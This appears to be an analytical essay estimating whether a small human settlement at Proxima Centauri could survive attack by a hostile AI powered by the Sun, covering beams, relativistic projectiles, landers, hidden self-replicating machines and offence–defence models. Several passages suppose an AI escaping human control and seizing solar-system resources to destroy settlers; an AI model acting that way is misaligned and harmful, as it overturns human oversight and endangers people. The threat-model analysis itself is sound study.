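According to Space-Warfare-Analysis, Millidge assumed that an aperture of about 1,000 km could focus nearly all of a beam's power onto a spot a few hundred kilometres across in another galaxy. But the spot would be 29 million km in radius, and shrinking it to 300 km would take an aperture of nearly 100 million km, two thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Space-Warfare-Analysis correctly identifies this mistake but exaggerates it, giving an aperture at least a thousand times wider than its own formula requires. It also objects that emitters spread across a galaxy could not stay synchronised during a battle. That objection does not apply to an attack on Proxima with a 1,000-km array, which light crosses in three thousandths of a second. Most of the problem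 with beam spreading also disappears at that shorter distance.

The attacker still needs a great deal of power. Sunlight at the Earth's distance delivers 1,361 watts per square metre. Matching that over a spot 49 km in radius takes about 10 terawatts, half of what humanity uses. A thousand times as much, 10,000 terawatts, would heat a dark steel plate to its melting point. The most powerful long-running lasers today produce about one megawatt, by Bailer-Jones's figures, so a weapon that could melt steel would have to be ten billion times as powerful. A machine that had surrounded the Sun with collectors could power such a weapon, because the Sun gives out nearly 40 billion times as much power as the weapon would need.

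Bailer-Jones warns that a malevolent actor could use a laser built to launch spacecraft as a weapon. This would endanger people near the laser, but at Proxima the beam from a 100-gigawatt launch laser with a one-kilometre aperture would be only about a hundred-millionth as intense as sunlight on Earth.

A planet cannot dodge a beam, and astronomers can predict its orbit. An attacker sees Proxima b, Proxima Centauri's best-known planet, where it was 4.24 years ago, and the beam takes another 4.24 years to arrive. The targeting lag, the age of the attacker's information when the beam lands, is therefore about eight and a half years. The planet circles its star some 280 times in that period, but the attacker can still calculate where it will be. An aperture less than 8 km across could confine a beam to a planet the size of the Earth. Doubling the sunlight on such a planet would take about 170,000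 terawatts, or one two-billionth of the Sun's output, and would make an Earth-like world unliveable. An attacker who turned a third of the Sun's light into a beam could deliver enough energy in three weeks to blow the Earth apart. Settlers could shade their planet from the weaker beam with a mirror as wide as the planet, but they could not protect it from the stronger one.

A habitat can evade a beam by moving. If it unpredictably changes its speed by one metre per second, it will be some 270,000 km from its expected position after eight and a half years. The disc it could be in would then have 30 million times the area of the spot the beam heats. An attacker with 10,000 terawatts who heated each spot for ten minutes would need about 570 years to cover the disc, and the habitat would keep moving during that time. If the beam did hit the habitat, an engine that accelerated it at a thousandth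 of Earth's gravity would move it out of the spot in under an hour, and the attacker would not see it leave until more than four years later.

Millidge emphasizes this kind of dodging, but it protects settlers less well at Proxima than in another galaxy. An attacker with a third of the Sun's output could give every point within one astronomical unit of Proxima the same ten minutes of heating in about five days, without knowing where anything was. Habitats scattered over a region 100 astronomical units in radius would be safer, because heating the whole region this way would take 140 years.

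Ten minutes of such heating would wreck exposed solar panels and radiators, but it would burn away at most a few centimetres of rock. People behind a metre of concrete, which they need anyway to block cosmic rays, would probably survive. They could also put a mirror on the side facing the Sun, since they know the beam must come from there. A mirror that reflected 99.9 per cent of the light would cut the heating a thousandfold. It would need an anchor, because light a thousand times as strong as sunlight would push on each square kilometre with about 9,000 newtons. The mirror would also have to be in place beforehand, because the beam would arrive without warning.

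Millidge also proposes hiding behind a black hole. Space-Warfare-Analysis objects that a black hole bends light around itself and focuses it on whatever is behind it. Settlers at Proxima could not try this anyway, because the nearest known black hole is more than a thousand light-years away.

### Projectiles

A relativistic projectile, often called a relativistic kill vehicle, is an object that destroys by impact alone at a large fraction of the speed of light. Bailer-Jones points out that anyone could take a craft moving at a tenth of that speed for a weapon, and the energies explain why. The table also shows how much warning settlers would get. Light from the launch takes D/c to reach them and the projectile takes D/v, so the warning time is

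D/v − D/c

The last column applies if they miss the launch and first see the projectile one astronomical unit away.

| Speed | Energy per kilogram, in megatons of TNT | Warning if they see the launch | Warning if they first see it at 1 au |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2c | 0.44 | 17 years | 33 minutes |
| 0.5c | 3.3 | 4.2 years | 8 minutes |
| 0.9c | 28 | under 6 months | 55 seconds |
| 0.99c | 131 | 16 days | 5 seconds |

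A projectile travelling at 0.99c follows so closely behind its own light that defenders would have little warning. Space-Warfare-Analysis says such a projectile would arrive years before its light, but that is impossible, because nothing slower than light can outrun the light it gives off.

An attacker could devastate a planet with a simple projectile moving at a large fraction of the speed of light (c). The asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs released energy on the order of 100 million megatons of TNT. A projectile of about 3,600 tonnes would carry that much energy at 0.9c, as would one of about 230,000 tonnes at 0.2c. Humanity uses roughly that much energy in 700 years, while the Sun emits it in about a thousandth of a second.

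Habitats are harder to hit, but a projectile, unlike a beam, can correct its course in flight. By the time a projectile travelling at 0.9c arrives, the attacker's original information is nine years old. A habitat that has drifted unpredictably at one metre per second over those years is about 280,000 km off its expected track. If the projectile carries a telescope that can detect the habitat's waste heat from 50 astronomical units away, it has under eight hours to correct its course and must change its sideways speed by about 10 km per second. A chemical rocket can do that if nine tenths of its mass is fuel. If the habitat had drifted at 100 metres per second, the projectile would need a change of 1,000 km per second, which no chemical rocket could supply. Settlers can therefore use a little fuel to vary their habitats' motion and force the attacker to build larger telescopes and better engines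 into every projectile.

An attacker might send a swarm of pellets so that it doesn't have to aim precisely. A one-gram pellet at 0.9c carries as much energy as 28,000 tonnes of TNT, nearly twice that of the Hiroshima bomb. Sending one pellet for every square kilometre of the disc in which the slower habitat might be would take 250,000 tonnes of pellets. Accelerating them would take as much energy as the Sun gives out in less than a tenth of a second. The habitat that drifts at 100 metres per second would require ten thousand times as many pellets and about 13 minutes of the Sun's output. A machine that had surrounded the Sun with collectors could supply that much energy, but any other attacker would find it difficult.

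Slower swarms are closer to existing plans. Bailer-Jones expects people to launch hundreds or thousands of light sails, because the laser costs far more than each sail. A two-gram sail at 0.2c has the energy of about 900 tonnes of TNT. A thick atmosphere would stop it, but a habitat in space has no atmosphere around it.

### What space does to a projectile

Interstellar gas and dust wear down anything that moves fast through them. In *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016) calculated the damage to a gram-sized craft travelling to Alpha Centauri at 0.2c. Heavy atoms in the gas leave tiny tracks of damaged material, up to a tenth of a millimetre deep in quartz and much less in graphite. Dust does more harm. Each grain boils away a small crater, and together the grains strip about half a millimetre from the front surface,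 or up to three times that if the route contains as much gas and dust as some measurements indicate. Melting goes deeper, but a graphite shield one to three millimetres thick should be enough. Bailer-Jones cites a more cautious thickness of about a centimetre.

Dust between here and Proxima does not protect settlers from a projectile travelling at 0.2c. Hoang and colleagues found that a single 15-micrometre grain would destroy a whole spacecraft at that speed, but the standard model of interstellar dust puts the chance of meeting one at about 1 in 10⁵⁰. Measurements of large grains entering the Solar System suggest a higher chance, though still less than one in ten million over a 20-year flight. Small grains are much more common, and would hit a thin probe flying edge-on every 3.2 seconds, with about 0.04 joules per impact, according to *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima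 Centauri System* (2026).

Dust may wear away much faster projectiles before they arrive. Hoang and colleagues calculate that a grain removes material in proportion to its energy. If that held at 0.9c, a projectile would lose between 3 and 9 centimetres, which is more than the whole length of a compact one-gram pellet. This is a rough estimate, because they studied speeds only up to 0.5c and a faster grain deposits more of its energy deep inside the target. An attacker could shield the pellets behind a thick nose and release them near the end of the journey. *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (2015) notes that collisions with matter might prevent travel very close to the speed of light.

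Defenders could supply the large dust grains that nature does not. To ensure that every gram-sized craft hits a 15-micrometre grain, they would need about 5 kg of dust per square kilometre, at least thirty times as much as lies along the whole route from the Sun. A screen 10 km in radius would take about 1.5 tonnes, and one as wide as the Earth about 600,000 tonnes, the mass of an asteroid some 80 metres across. The screen must be far enough from the settlement for the wreckage to disperse before it arrives. Because the dust would drift away, the settlers would do best to store it until they saw a launch.

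The amount of dust needed grows with the length of the projectile. A one-tonne needle of the same shape is a hundred times longer than a one-gram craft, so boiling it away takes a hundred times as much dust per square kilometre. The attacker can also fly something ahead to clear the path. Hoang and colleagues mention a thin foil some distance in front of the craft, which would make grains explode before they reached it, and a pair of craft in line, one of which sweeps dust aside for the other with a laser. They rule out repelling grains with an electric charge, because at 0.2c a grain would have to come within a nanometre before the charge could turn it back.

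### Seeing a projectile and pushing it aside

A small sideways push can make a projectile that has stopped steering miss its target, if the push comes early enough. If the projectile is moving at 0.9c and is one light-year away, changing its sideways velocity by 0.3 metres per second makes it miss by 10,000 km, more than the radius of the Earth. At one astronomical unit, the same miss requires a change of 18 km per second.

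Settlers cannot deliver the first of these pushes from home. By the time they see the launch, the projectile is already nine tenths of the way to them, and their laser then needs time to reach it. If they first see it at a distance d, the earliest shot meets it at

d × (1 − v/c) / (1 + v/c)

| Speed | Where settlers first see it | Where their first shot meets it | Push for a 10,000-km miss |
|---|---|---|---|
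| 0.2c | At launch | 2.8 light-years away | 0.02 m/s |
| 0.2c | 100 au away | 67 au away | 60 m/s |
| 0.9c | At launch | 0.22 light-years away | 1.3 m/s |
| 0.9c | 100 au away | 5.3 au away | 3.4 km/s |

Space-Warfare-Analysis gives defenders 4,000 seconds to deal with a 0.9c projectile one light-hour away. But if they first see it at that distance, the light has taken 3,600 seconds to reach them, so they have 400 left. The critique also argues that deflection takes a lot of energy, about 10²⁰ joules for a million-tonne projectile. Light pressure alone would deflect it with about a tenth of that, and boiling material off the surface should take much less. Even 10²⁰ joules is only a millionth of the energy the projectile carries.

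Pushing an incoming projectile in the right direction is harder. A laser next to the target pushes the projectile straight back along its path, which hardly changes where it goes. To move it sideways, the settlers need lasers well to the side of that path, or they must heat a slanted surface on the projectile so that vapour shoots out at an angle. A projectile with a working engine can steer back on course, so the settlers must also blind it or wreck the engine.

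It may be easier to destroy a small projectile outright. Boiling away a kilogram of rock or metal takes around 10 million joules, about a ten-billionth of its kinetic energy at 0.9c. The vapour keeps coming at the same speed, but it spreads. If the defenders vaporise the projectile 5.3 astronomical units out and the vapour expands at 1 km per second, it arrives 49 minutes later as a disc nearly 3,000 km in radius. For a one-kilogram projectile, each square metre receives only about as much energy as three seconds of sunlight, but it arrives as particle radiation, which would be dangerous to anyone behind thin walls.

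These defences all depend on finding the projectile early. *Detectability of Thermal Emission from Sub-Relativistic Objects* (Hoang and Loeb, 2020) calculates how brightly a fast object glows as it runs into gas and absorbs sunlight. In its detailed results, the James Webb Space Telescope could detect an object 100 astronomical units away only if it were about 400 metres in size. The limit for a 100-metre object is 10 units, and something half a metre across becomes visible only at about the Earth's distance from the Sun. The paper's summary is more optimistic, giving a range of roughly 100 units for objects of about 100 metres or more moving at 0.1c or faster. Proxima is much dimmer than the Sun and would warm an incoming object less. Most projectiles would therefore be very close before a telescope like Webb could detect them.

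Hoang and Loeb add that most surveys throw out anything that moves too fast across the sky. An object on a collision course hardly moves across the sky, so astronomers can use longer exposures to look for it. But it comes from nearly the same direction as the Sun, which would be one of the brightest stars in Proxima's sky. Astronomers trying to receive laser signals from a probe would face the same glare, and Bailer-Jones suggests blocking the star's light with a coronagraph, a mask inside the telescope.

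Defenders could also shine light along the approach and look for reflections. Garcia-Escartin and Chamorro-Posada propose searching for extreme changes of colour in light reflected by fast craft. A mirror approaching at 0.9c would return light at one nineteenth of its original wavelength, so an infrared beam of one micrometre would come back as hard ultraviolet, a shift no natural object near Proxima would produce. A fast craft also scatters the faint microwave glow that fills the universe, and *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* treats this scattering as another possible sign.

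Settlers would gain most from placing small observatories along the line to the Sun. An observatory one light-year out can see the projectile as it passes, but if the projectile is travelling at 0.9c, the warning reaches Proxima only about six weeks before impact. If the observatory has its own laser or a store of dust, it can deflect the projectile at once, when a push of 0.3 metres per second is enough to make it miss. Settlers would have to build the observatory decades before an attack, and an attacker could see it and destroy it first.

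### Landings

Beams and projectiles can kill settlers, but they cannot take over a star system. A machine that wants Proxima's resources, or wants to be sure that nobody survives, has to send something that stops there. (A hostile AI might also send itself as a message, which needs no brakes.)

A lander or boarding craft that brakes with a rocket points its exhaust at the defenders. The visible light of a very powerful drive would be detectable from much farther away than settlers need. Even the X-rays from a large fusion engine would be detectable from about one light-year away, according to Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*. That is plenty for settlers watching for an approaching ship, though it is little use in searching for aliens around other stars. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal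 Survey* notes that relativity also concentrates the light from an approaching ship's exhaust towards the observer. At 0.2c that would roughly double its brightness.

An invader could be smaller, such as a 10-tonne lander with a fusion exhaust moving at 3% of the speed of light that slows at a hundredth of Earth's gravity. Its engine would put out about 4 gigawatts. If a tenth of that escaped as light, a telescope as sensitive as Webb could see the lander from about 300 astronomical units away, with roughly a year of braking left. That is long enough for settlers to aim at it, if they have been looking in the right place. The lander could not dodge much, because any thrust it used for dodging would no longer slow it down.

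A magnetic sail can slow an arriving craft without braking fuel. The craft runs a large current round a loop of superconducting wire, and the loop's magnetic field pushes against charged particles in the thin gas between the stars. *Universal scaling relation for magnetic sails* (Gros, 2017) gives a design for a craft arriving at Proxima at 0.1c. The loop would have a radius of 1,600 km, and the whole craft would have a mass of 1,500 tonnes, about half of it sail. It would slow down over the last 0.37 light-years of a 58-year trip. A fusion rocket with an exhaust speed of 0.03c would need about 28 tonnes at the start of braking for every tonne that stopped, so the sail saves more than nine tenths of the mass.

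A slower journey reduces the mass further. Gros gets it down to 400 tonnes if the journey may take 100 years. A trip to the star Trappist-1 at one three-hundredth of the speed of light needs only 1.5 tonnes, but takes 12,000 years. A machine that could wait that long could land with very little mass.

In *Combining Magnetic and Electric Sails for Interstellar Deceleration*, Perakis and Hein (2016) found that a fairly small craft could stop more quickly by using a magnetic sail first and then an electric sail. An electric sail repels charged particles with long, high-voltage wires, and works best at low speeds, where a magnetic sail grows weak. An 8,250-kg craft using both would slow from 0.05c in about 29 years, compared with 40 for a magnetic sail alone. This estimate may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the braking force follows a simple power of the speed, which Gros's later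 simulations do not support. In one test case, he found that the braking area was a quarter of what earlier researchers had calculated.

A light sail arriving at another star has no laser there to stop it, but *Propulsion of Spacecrafts to Relativistic Speeds Using Natural Astrophysical Sources* (2020) notes that starlight can slow a sail near a low-mass star. This would work poorly at Proxima because it emits less than a five-hundredth of the Sun's light.

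A magnetic sail has no flame, but it gives off radio waves. According to an article on Centauri Dreams, it could also create a shock wave in the gas ahead of the craft that shines in anything from visible light to X-rays. The published estimates are for large or very fast ships, whereas the 8-tonne craft sheds its energy at an average of only one gigawatt over 29 years, and most of that goes into moving gas. Nobody seems to have calculated how far away settlers could detect it. They would at least have had time to prepare, since light from the launch reaches them in just over four years, while a machine cruising at 0.05c takes 85.

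### A machine growing in the outer system

A self-replicating probe's best plan of attack may be to stop well before it reaches the settlers and copy itself, which takes only some rock or ice and enough time. Ellery argues that most stars in the Milky Way's disc contain enough heavy elements to have suitable raw material around them. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) suggests that a probe might find such material in places like the Oort cloud, the huge shell of icy bodies round the Solar System, and that it might also lie dormant. The Oort clouds of neighbouring stars almost touch, according to Vidal and colleagues, and objects from other stars probably outnumber native ones in ours. If Proxima has similar outskirts, one more cold object from another star would attract little attention there.

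A Webb-like telescope could detect a lander's engine from up to 300 astronomical units away. A lander that finished braking 10,000 units from Proxima would never come within that range, but it would get very little starlight, so it would have to bring or build a reactor.

A hidden machine's waste heat would eventually reveal it. A telescope's detection range grows with the square root of the target's power, so the Webb-like telescope that could detect a crewed ship's 100 megawatts from about 50 units could detect a terawatt of industry, a twentieth of what humanity uses, from about 5,000 units. If the machine began with one megawatt and doubled its industry every year, it would reach a terawatt after 20 years. At 10,000 units, it could grow to four terawatts before being detected, which would take two more years. Space-Warfare-Analysis argues that spreading habitats out does not reduce their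 total waste heat, and the same applies to hidden industry. But spreading out makes each piece fainter, which helps whichever side is trying to hide.

Searching the sky takes longer than these ranges suggest. Webb's mid-infrared camera covers about 2.3 square arcminutes per exposure, and needs nearly three hours to reach the sensitivity that Hoang and Loeb assume. One such telescope would need about 20,000 years to search the whole sky once. To search it every year, the settlers would need about 20,000 such telescopes, or telescopes with a much wider view. They could start with the direction of the Sun, but a machine with decades to spare could approach from another direction.

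In his work on searching the Solar System for alien probes, Ellery expects self-replicating probes to work among the asteroids and on the Moon. He concludes that traces of asteroid mining would be difficult to tell from natural processes. Nuclear reactors should leave a clearer sign. He thinks a probe could build one from lunar material, similar to Magnox, an early British type that runs on natural uranium. Uranium fission produces neodymium-144 and barium-137, so the ground near an old reactor would contain too much of both compared with thorium-232. Settlers could measure those ratios in samples from moons and asteroids. Ellery also suggests that a visiting probe might bury gifts on the Moon in exchange for what it took, which a hostile probe would have no reason to do.

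Reactor waste shows where a machine has been, but defenders would rather find the machine itself while it is still small. *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes looking for glints, the sharp reflections from flat artificial surfaces. Telescope searches near the Earth in the early 1980s found nothing, but a later study of photographic plates from the 1950s produced two preliminary candidates. A probe could be painted black to avoid detection, and far from the star there would be almost no light to reflect.

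Keeping a catalogue of small bodies is more promising. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* suggests tracking the millions of known small bodies in the Solar System and looking for odd behaviour, including among those at the balance points of a planet's orbit, where an object can stay with little thrust. Vidal and colleagues expect the wide-field Rubin and Roman telescopes, together with machine learning, to make such searches much more systematic. Settlers who kept a complete catalogue from the start would notice when an asteroid lost mass or changed its path. Their own mining would cause many false alarms, so they would also need to record everything they moved.

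Settlers who found a young colony of machines would still have to reach it. If the colony were 10,000 astronomical units away, a craft travelling at 100 km per second, about six times as fast as Voyager 1, would take nearly 500 years. A craft at 0.01c would take 16 years, during which a colony that doubled every year would grow 65,000 times larger. A laser beam would arrive in 58 days, and with a 1,000-km aperture its spot would be less than two kilometres in radius. But the settlers would have to know the target's position very precisely, and a colony spread over many bodies would give them many targets.

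If the settlers leave the machine alone, distance no longer protects them. When a shot fired from 10,000 astronomical units away arrives, the information used to aim it is less than four months old. In that time, a habitat drifting unpredictably at one metre per second moves only about 10,000 km from its predicted position, compared with 270,000 km if the attacker were at the Sun.

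## Does distance favour the defender?

Settlers could dodge a beam, push a projectile aside or shoot at a lander while it brakes. Scholars of war compare the cost of attack with the cost of defence and call the result the offence–defence balance. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3:1. A situation is defence-dominant when holding something costs much less than taking it.

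The offense-defense balance depends on the objective, the form of conflict and the opponents, as Garfinkel and Dafoe explain in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), so no single ratio covers every kind of attack. An AI that wants Proxima's rock and starlight has to defeat the settlers and then hold the system. If it only wants to ruin the settlement, it can send projectiles without landing.

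Making certain that nobody survives is harder. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* (2016) reports that Finnish researcher Janne Korhonen compared people under alien attack to ants in a house. He argued that a few survivors could repopulate the planet, learn from the attacker's technology and prepare to retaliate, so an attacker that might miss someone could never be sure of winning. But Korhonen was writing about Earth, where survivors can breathe the air. The same article cites astrobiologist Charles Cockell, who says that space habitats are extremely fragile and that one large hole in a dome could kill thousands.

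### The case for the defender

*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (Millidge, 2025) argues that an attacker would have to use far more resources than a defender. The attacker must accelerate mass across the distance between them, and it loses that mass even if it hits nothing. It also acts on old information. The defender already has factories, telescopes and lasers in place, and its information about an incoming projectile improves as the projectile gets closer. In Millidge's view, a war between galaxies would last millions of years or more, and the attacker would lose more than it could gain.

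He never quantifies the balance between attacker and defender. Going by the energy figures for projectiles at 0.9c, the attacker uses about ten billion times as much energy as the defender if the defender boils away a small projectile, and at least a million times as much if it deflects a large one. These ratios leave out the effort of finding the projectile, which may be the larger part of the defender's work.

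Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, presented Millidge's argument in a 2026 video. He concludes that if attacking isn't worthwhile, each galaxy will probably remain with whoever colonised it first. Events in the first few million years of settlement would then permanently determine who owns what. He contrasts this outcome with the "dark forest", a science fiction idea in which every civilisation fears being destroyed by the others.

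A commenter on an online forum about AI applied similar reasoning to single stars, picturing them as castles with moats light-years wide. He imagined an enormous ship that burns nearly all its antimatter fuel on the way and arrives the size of a couple of vending machines. The defenders see its engine flare brightly as it brakes, and they have time to build an overwhelming number of weapons. But both sides in his scenario were superintelligent, because he was writing about an AI trying to regain control of a rebellious copy of itself. He also allowed for exceptions, such as an attacker with much better technology or codes that could disable the defender. A superintelligence attacking human settlers would probably have better technology than they did.

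Earth orbit offers a small example of defence by dispersal. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance there decisively towards defence.

All these arguments favour whoever already holds the star, and that might not be the settlers. If a faster machine got there first, the settlers would be the invaders, and the more space favours defence, the worse their position would be. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, describes what happens to a probe that arrives at 0.01c in a system where someone else has already built. Its long braking reveals it, and it arrives with little fuel, so the occupiers can quarantine or neutralise it. A crewed ship would be in the same position, with a thousand people on board.

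### From equal galaxies to a small settlement

Millidge's two galaxies are about equally strong and technologically mature, and the defender has prepared for war long in advance. Comparing equal sides is a standard way to measure the balance between attack and defence, and the result could have favoured the attacker. Space-Warfare-Analysis therefore goes too far when it objects that assuming equal sides makes the result circular. However, the comparison does not show whether a weak defender would survive.

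Millidge says offence and defence are "much more finely balanced" between neighbouring star systems, though he thinks the defender keeps a small advantage if it takes the same precautions. He also considers a young civilisation highly vulnerable to a first strike, and destroying it would take far fewer resources than destroying an experienced one. A first settlement at Proxima would be both young and close to its attacker.

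Most of the difference comes from the age of the attacker's information. When a beam from Andromeda reaches the Milky Way, the information used to aim it is five million years old, and a habitat that drifts unpredictably at one metre per second could be about 1,000 astronomical units from its expected position. At Proxima's distance, the same habitat would be 270,000 km from its expected position, so the area the attacker has to search is about 350 billion times smaller. The defender would also have less than six months between seeing the launch of a 0.9c projectile and its arrival, compared with more than a quarter of a million years for one launched from Andromeda.

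Preparation also demands a lot of the defender. Millidge's ideal defender takes its stars apart, stores the hydrogen in billions of mobile habitats and keeps them all moving at random. It gives up some energy and, because its computers are far apart, some speed of thought. These losses are permanent, since a beam would leave it no time to scatter. It also keeps spare factories switched off and cold, so that an attacker cannot find them. A settlement of a thousand people could hardly do any of this, because it might have one habitat, one set of machine tools and nobody to spare for a second site.

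Wiblin makes the same point about humanity today, which lives on one planet whose orbit is predictable billions of years ahead. He is somewhat reassured that no alien civilisation has destroyed the Earth in the past billion years, which makes an attack in the next thousand unlikely. But that record is not evidence about the risk from an AI that people build themselves.

### An attacker with the whole Sun

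A high offence–defence balance protects the weaker side only if the balance exceeds the gap in resources. At 0.9c, each kilogram carries about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules, and the Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second. The Sun's whole output could therefore, in principle, power the launch of about 3 billion kg per second at 0.9c, or about 900 projectiles per second, each with the energy of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Mercury alone could supply the material for about three million years.

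No real launcher would be perfectly efficient, so suppose the attacker can put a third of the Sun's output into projectiles. If the settlers use as much power as humanity does now, about 20 terawatts, the attacker has about six trillion times as much power. The settlers would then lose even if space strongly favoured the defender. If each watt of defence could offset a million watts of attack, they would fall far short, and even if it could offset ten billion, they would need more than 600 times as much power as they have.

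To break even at ten billion to one, the settlers would need around 13,000 terawatts. At a million to one, they would need 130 million terawatts, which is less than a thousandth of what Proxima emits. These figures understate the difficulty of defence, because they assume that the settlers see every projectile and that all the energy they use reaches its target. They also cover only projectiles, and an attacker with this much power could destroy a planet with a beam, however powerful the settlers' lasers were.

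Proxima is so dim that settlers who used all its light would still have far less power than an attacking AI that used all of the Sun's. Alpha Centauri A and B together emit about twice as much light as the Sun, so settlers there could in time match or even overtake their attacker.

The forum post *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes a scenario in which friendly AIs stay on Earth because the institutions that control them have no interest in space. A hostile AI escapes and uses the Solar System's unclaimed resources to build a laser with a beam wider than the Earth, or to steer a large asteroid into it. The post concludes that if resources can buy a decisive advantage, defenders must mobilise enough of them to beat any weapon that someone could build from the rest.

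A machine attacking Proxima could use resources that the settlers might think of as their own, such as the icy bodies around the star and the light of neighbouring stars. If the settlers had to match everything the attacker could mobilise, a settlement that stayed small and left the rest of the system empty would be less safe than one that spread through it. That requirement is probably too strict, because it ignores distance and any advantage that defenders have per unit of resources. With a million-to-one advantage, they would need to mobilise only a millionth of what the attacker could.

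### Can better weapons make up for smaller numbers?

Settlers who fight close to home might destroy many attackers for each machine they lose. A pair of equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War shows how far this would help. Suppose that R attackers fight G defenders, and that in each unit of time every attacker destroys r defenders and every defender destroys g attackers. Then

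dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, shows what follows. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

rR² − gG² = constant

The constant never changes sign, so the side with the greater initial strength wins. A side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, so a tenfold advantage in numbers cancels a hundredfold advantage in effectiveness. If 10,000 attacking machines meet 1,000 defending ones that are each a hundred times as effective, the two sides wipe each other out. If there are 11,000 attackers, they win with about 4,600 left.

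Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer (2024) use these equations in *Exploring Fermi's Paradox Using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* to decide who gets a planet when colonists arrive and find another civilisation there. The colonists fight a fixed share of the planet's population, and each side's effectiveness depends on its technology. In their example, 3,000 fighters with an effectiveness of 0.1 lose to 2,000 with 0.3, and 1,000 of the winners survive. A larger population gives the defender more fighters, so a settled planet does better in this model than an outpost. A settlement of a thousand people would have very few fighters unless it used machines.

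Lanchester's equations assume that every unit on one side can see and shoot at every unit on the other. That would be roughly true of machines that had already landed among the settlers. A beam fired from the Sun at habitats that keep changing course is closer to what MacKay calls unaimed fire, like artillery shelling a wood. Under unaimed fire, a side's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square, so a tenfold advantage in numbers offsets only a tenfold disadvantage in effectiveness. The attacker's strength is also inversely proportional to the area over which the defenders spread out, so settlers who scatter their habitats over a region ten times as wide make unaimed fire a hundred times less effective.

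If the 10,000 attackers arrive in ten waves of 1,000, the defenders can fight them one wave at a time, and by MacKay's formula about 950 of the 1,000 defenders survive. An attacker would try to make everything arrive at once, for example by launching its slowest machines first. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that the basic model has no reinforcements. Settlers with working factories could replace losses within weeks or months, while a replacement sent from the Sun at 0.2c would take 21 years to arrive.

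A small, very effective force can do better still when it has plenty of targets. MacKay considers a battle in which the larger side cannot use its full numbers, while the smaller side finds targets easily. With the same 10,000 attackers and 1,000 defenders, fewer than 1 per cent of the attackers remain when half the defenders are gone. With ordinary aimed fire, the battle would have ended in a draw. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether thousands of machines converging on one habitat could all attack it at once.

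None of these versions predicts real battles well. MacKay reports that they fit the Second World War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes poorly, and that researchers who fitted more flexible equations got very different results from one battle to another. Even the basic picture is wrong for projectiles, because a projectile can attack only once. Naval analysts treat missile fights as a series of salvoes, which seems closer to this case. If the settlers can stop 1,000 projectiles at a time, a salvo of 1,000 does no harm, but a salvo of 1,100 gets 100 through. Millidge thinks that lasers powered by a whole star might deal with hundreds or thousands of projectiles a second, but a third of the Sun's output could launch about a trillion one-gram pellets a second.

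### Who gains from delay?

A settlement starts small, but if its industry doubles every 20 years, it grows 32-fold in a century and about a millionfold in four centuries. The table starts with a settlement that uses 100 megawatts, the figure assumed earlier for a ship with a thousand people and their farms. It shows how many years pass before the settlers use as much power as humanity does today, and before they could stop a barrage powered by a third of the Sun's output.

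| Industry doubles every | Years to match humanity today | Years to stop the barrage at 10 billion to one | Years to stop it at a million to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18 | 27 | 40 |
| 5 years | 88 | 135 | 201 |
| 20 years | 352 | 539 | 804 |
| 50 years | 880 | 1,350 | 2,010 |

A doubling time of 50 years roughly matches the 1.4 per cent annual growth that Kennedy assumed in his wait calculation. Doubling every year would require machines that can copy themselves with little human help.

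The attacker could be ready much sooner. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, it would need 31 years to surround the Sun with collectors, and a 0.9c projectile would reach Proxima less than five years later. Settlers whose industry doubled every 20 years would therefore be safe from the barrage, at the more favourable ratio, only if the AI began work at least 500 years after they landed. If they had travelled at 0.01c, that would be more than 900 years after they left, and many people expect the danger this century.

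The settlers would get some warning, because a swarm of collectors would dim the Sun as seen from Proxima. But the machines would build most of the swarm in the last four years of construction, and the Sun's light takes four years to reach Proxima. By the time the settlers saw the Sun fade, the swarm would be finished or nearly so.

Distance does give a growing settlement one clear advantage, because it keeps growing while the attack is on its way. When the attacker launches, its information is already D/c years old, and the attack then takes D/v years to arrive. If the settlers' industry doubles every h years, in that time it grows by a factor of

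2^((D/c + D/v)/h)

The next table gives this factor for settlers whose industry doubles every 20 years.

| Distance | Attack at 0.9c | Attack at 0.2c |
|---|---|---|
| Proxima, 4.24 light-years | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Tau Ceti, 11.9 light-years | 2.4 | 12 |
| 100 light-years | 1,500 | 1 billion |

At Proxima the defender's advantage is slight. At 100 light-years, an attacker that launched just enough slow machines to beat the settlement it saw would be heavily outmatched on arrival. It could predict the growth and send more machines, and it could use faster projectiles, but it would still have to launch before it knew how strong the defenders would be. The formula assumes that growth can continue, which ultimately depends on the resources of the star and its planets.

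Growth might also shift the balance towards the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare a defender with someone building a wall along a border. Half a wall gives much less than half the protection of a whole one, because the attacker can go round the end. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, extra spending by both sides first helps the attacker, who finds the gaps, and later helps the defender, who closes them. The search for hidden machines around Proxima seems to follow this pattern. Settlers would need about 20,000 Webb-like telescopes to search the whole sky every year, and if they had 200, an attacker would have 99 per cent of the sky to hide in. But Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the pattern applies to missile defence, so growth may not give the defender the same advantage against projectiles.

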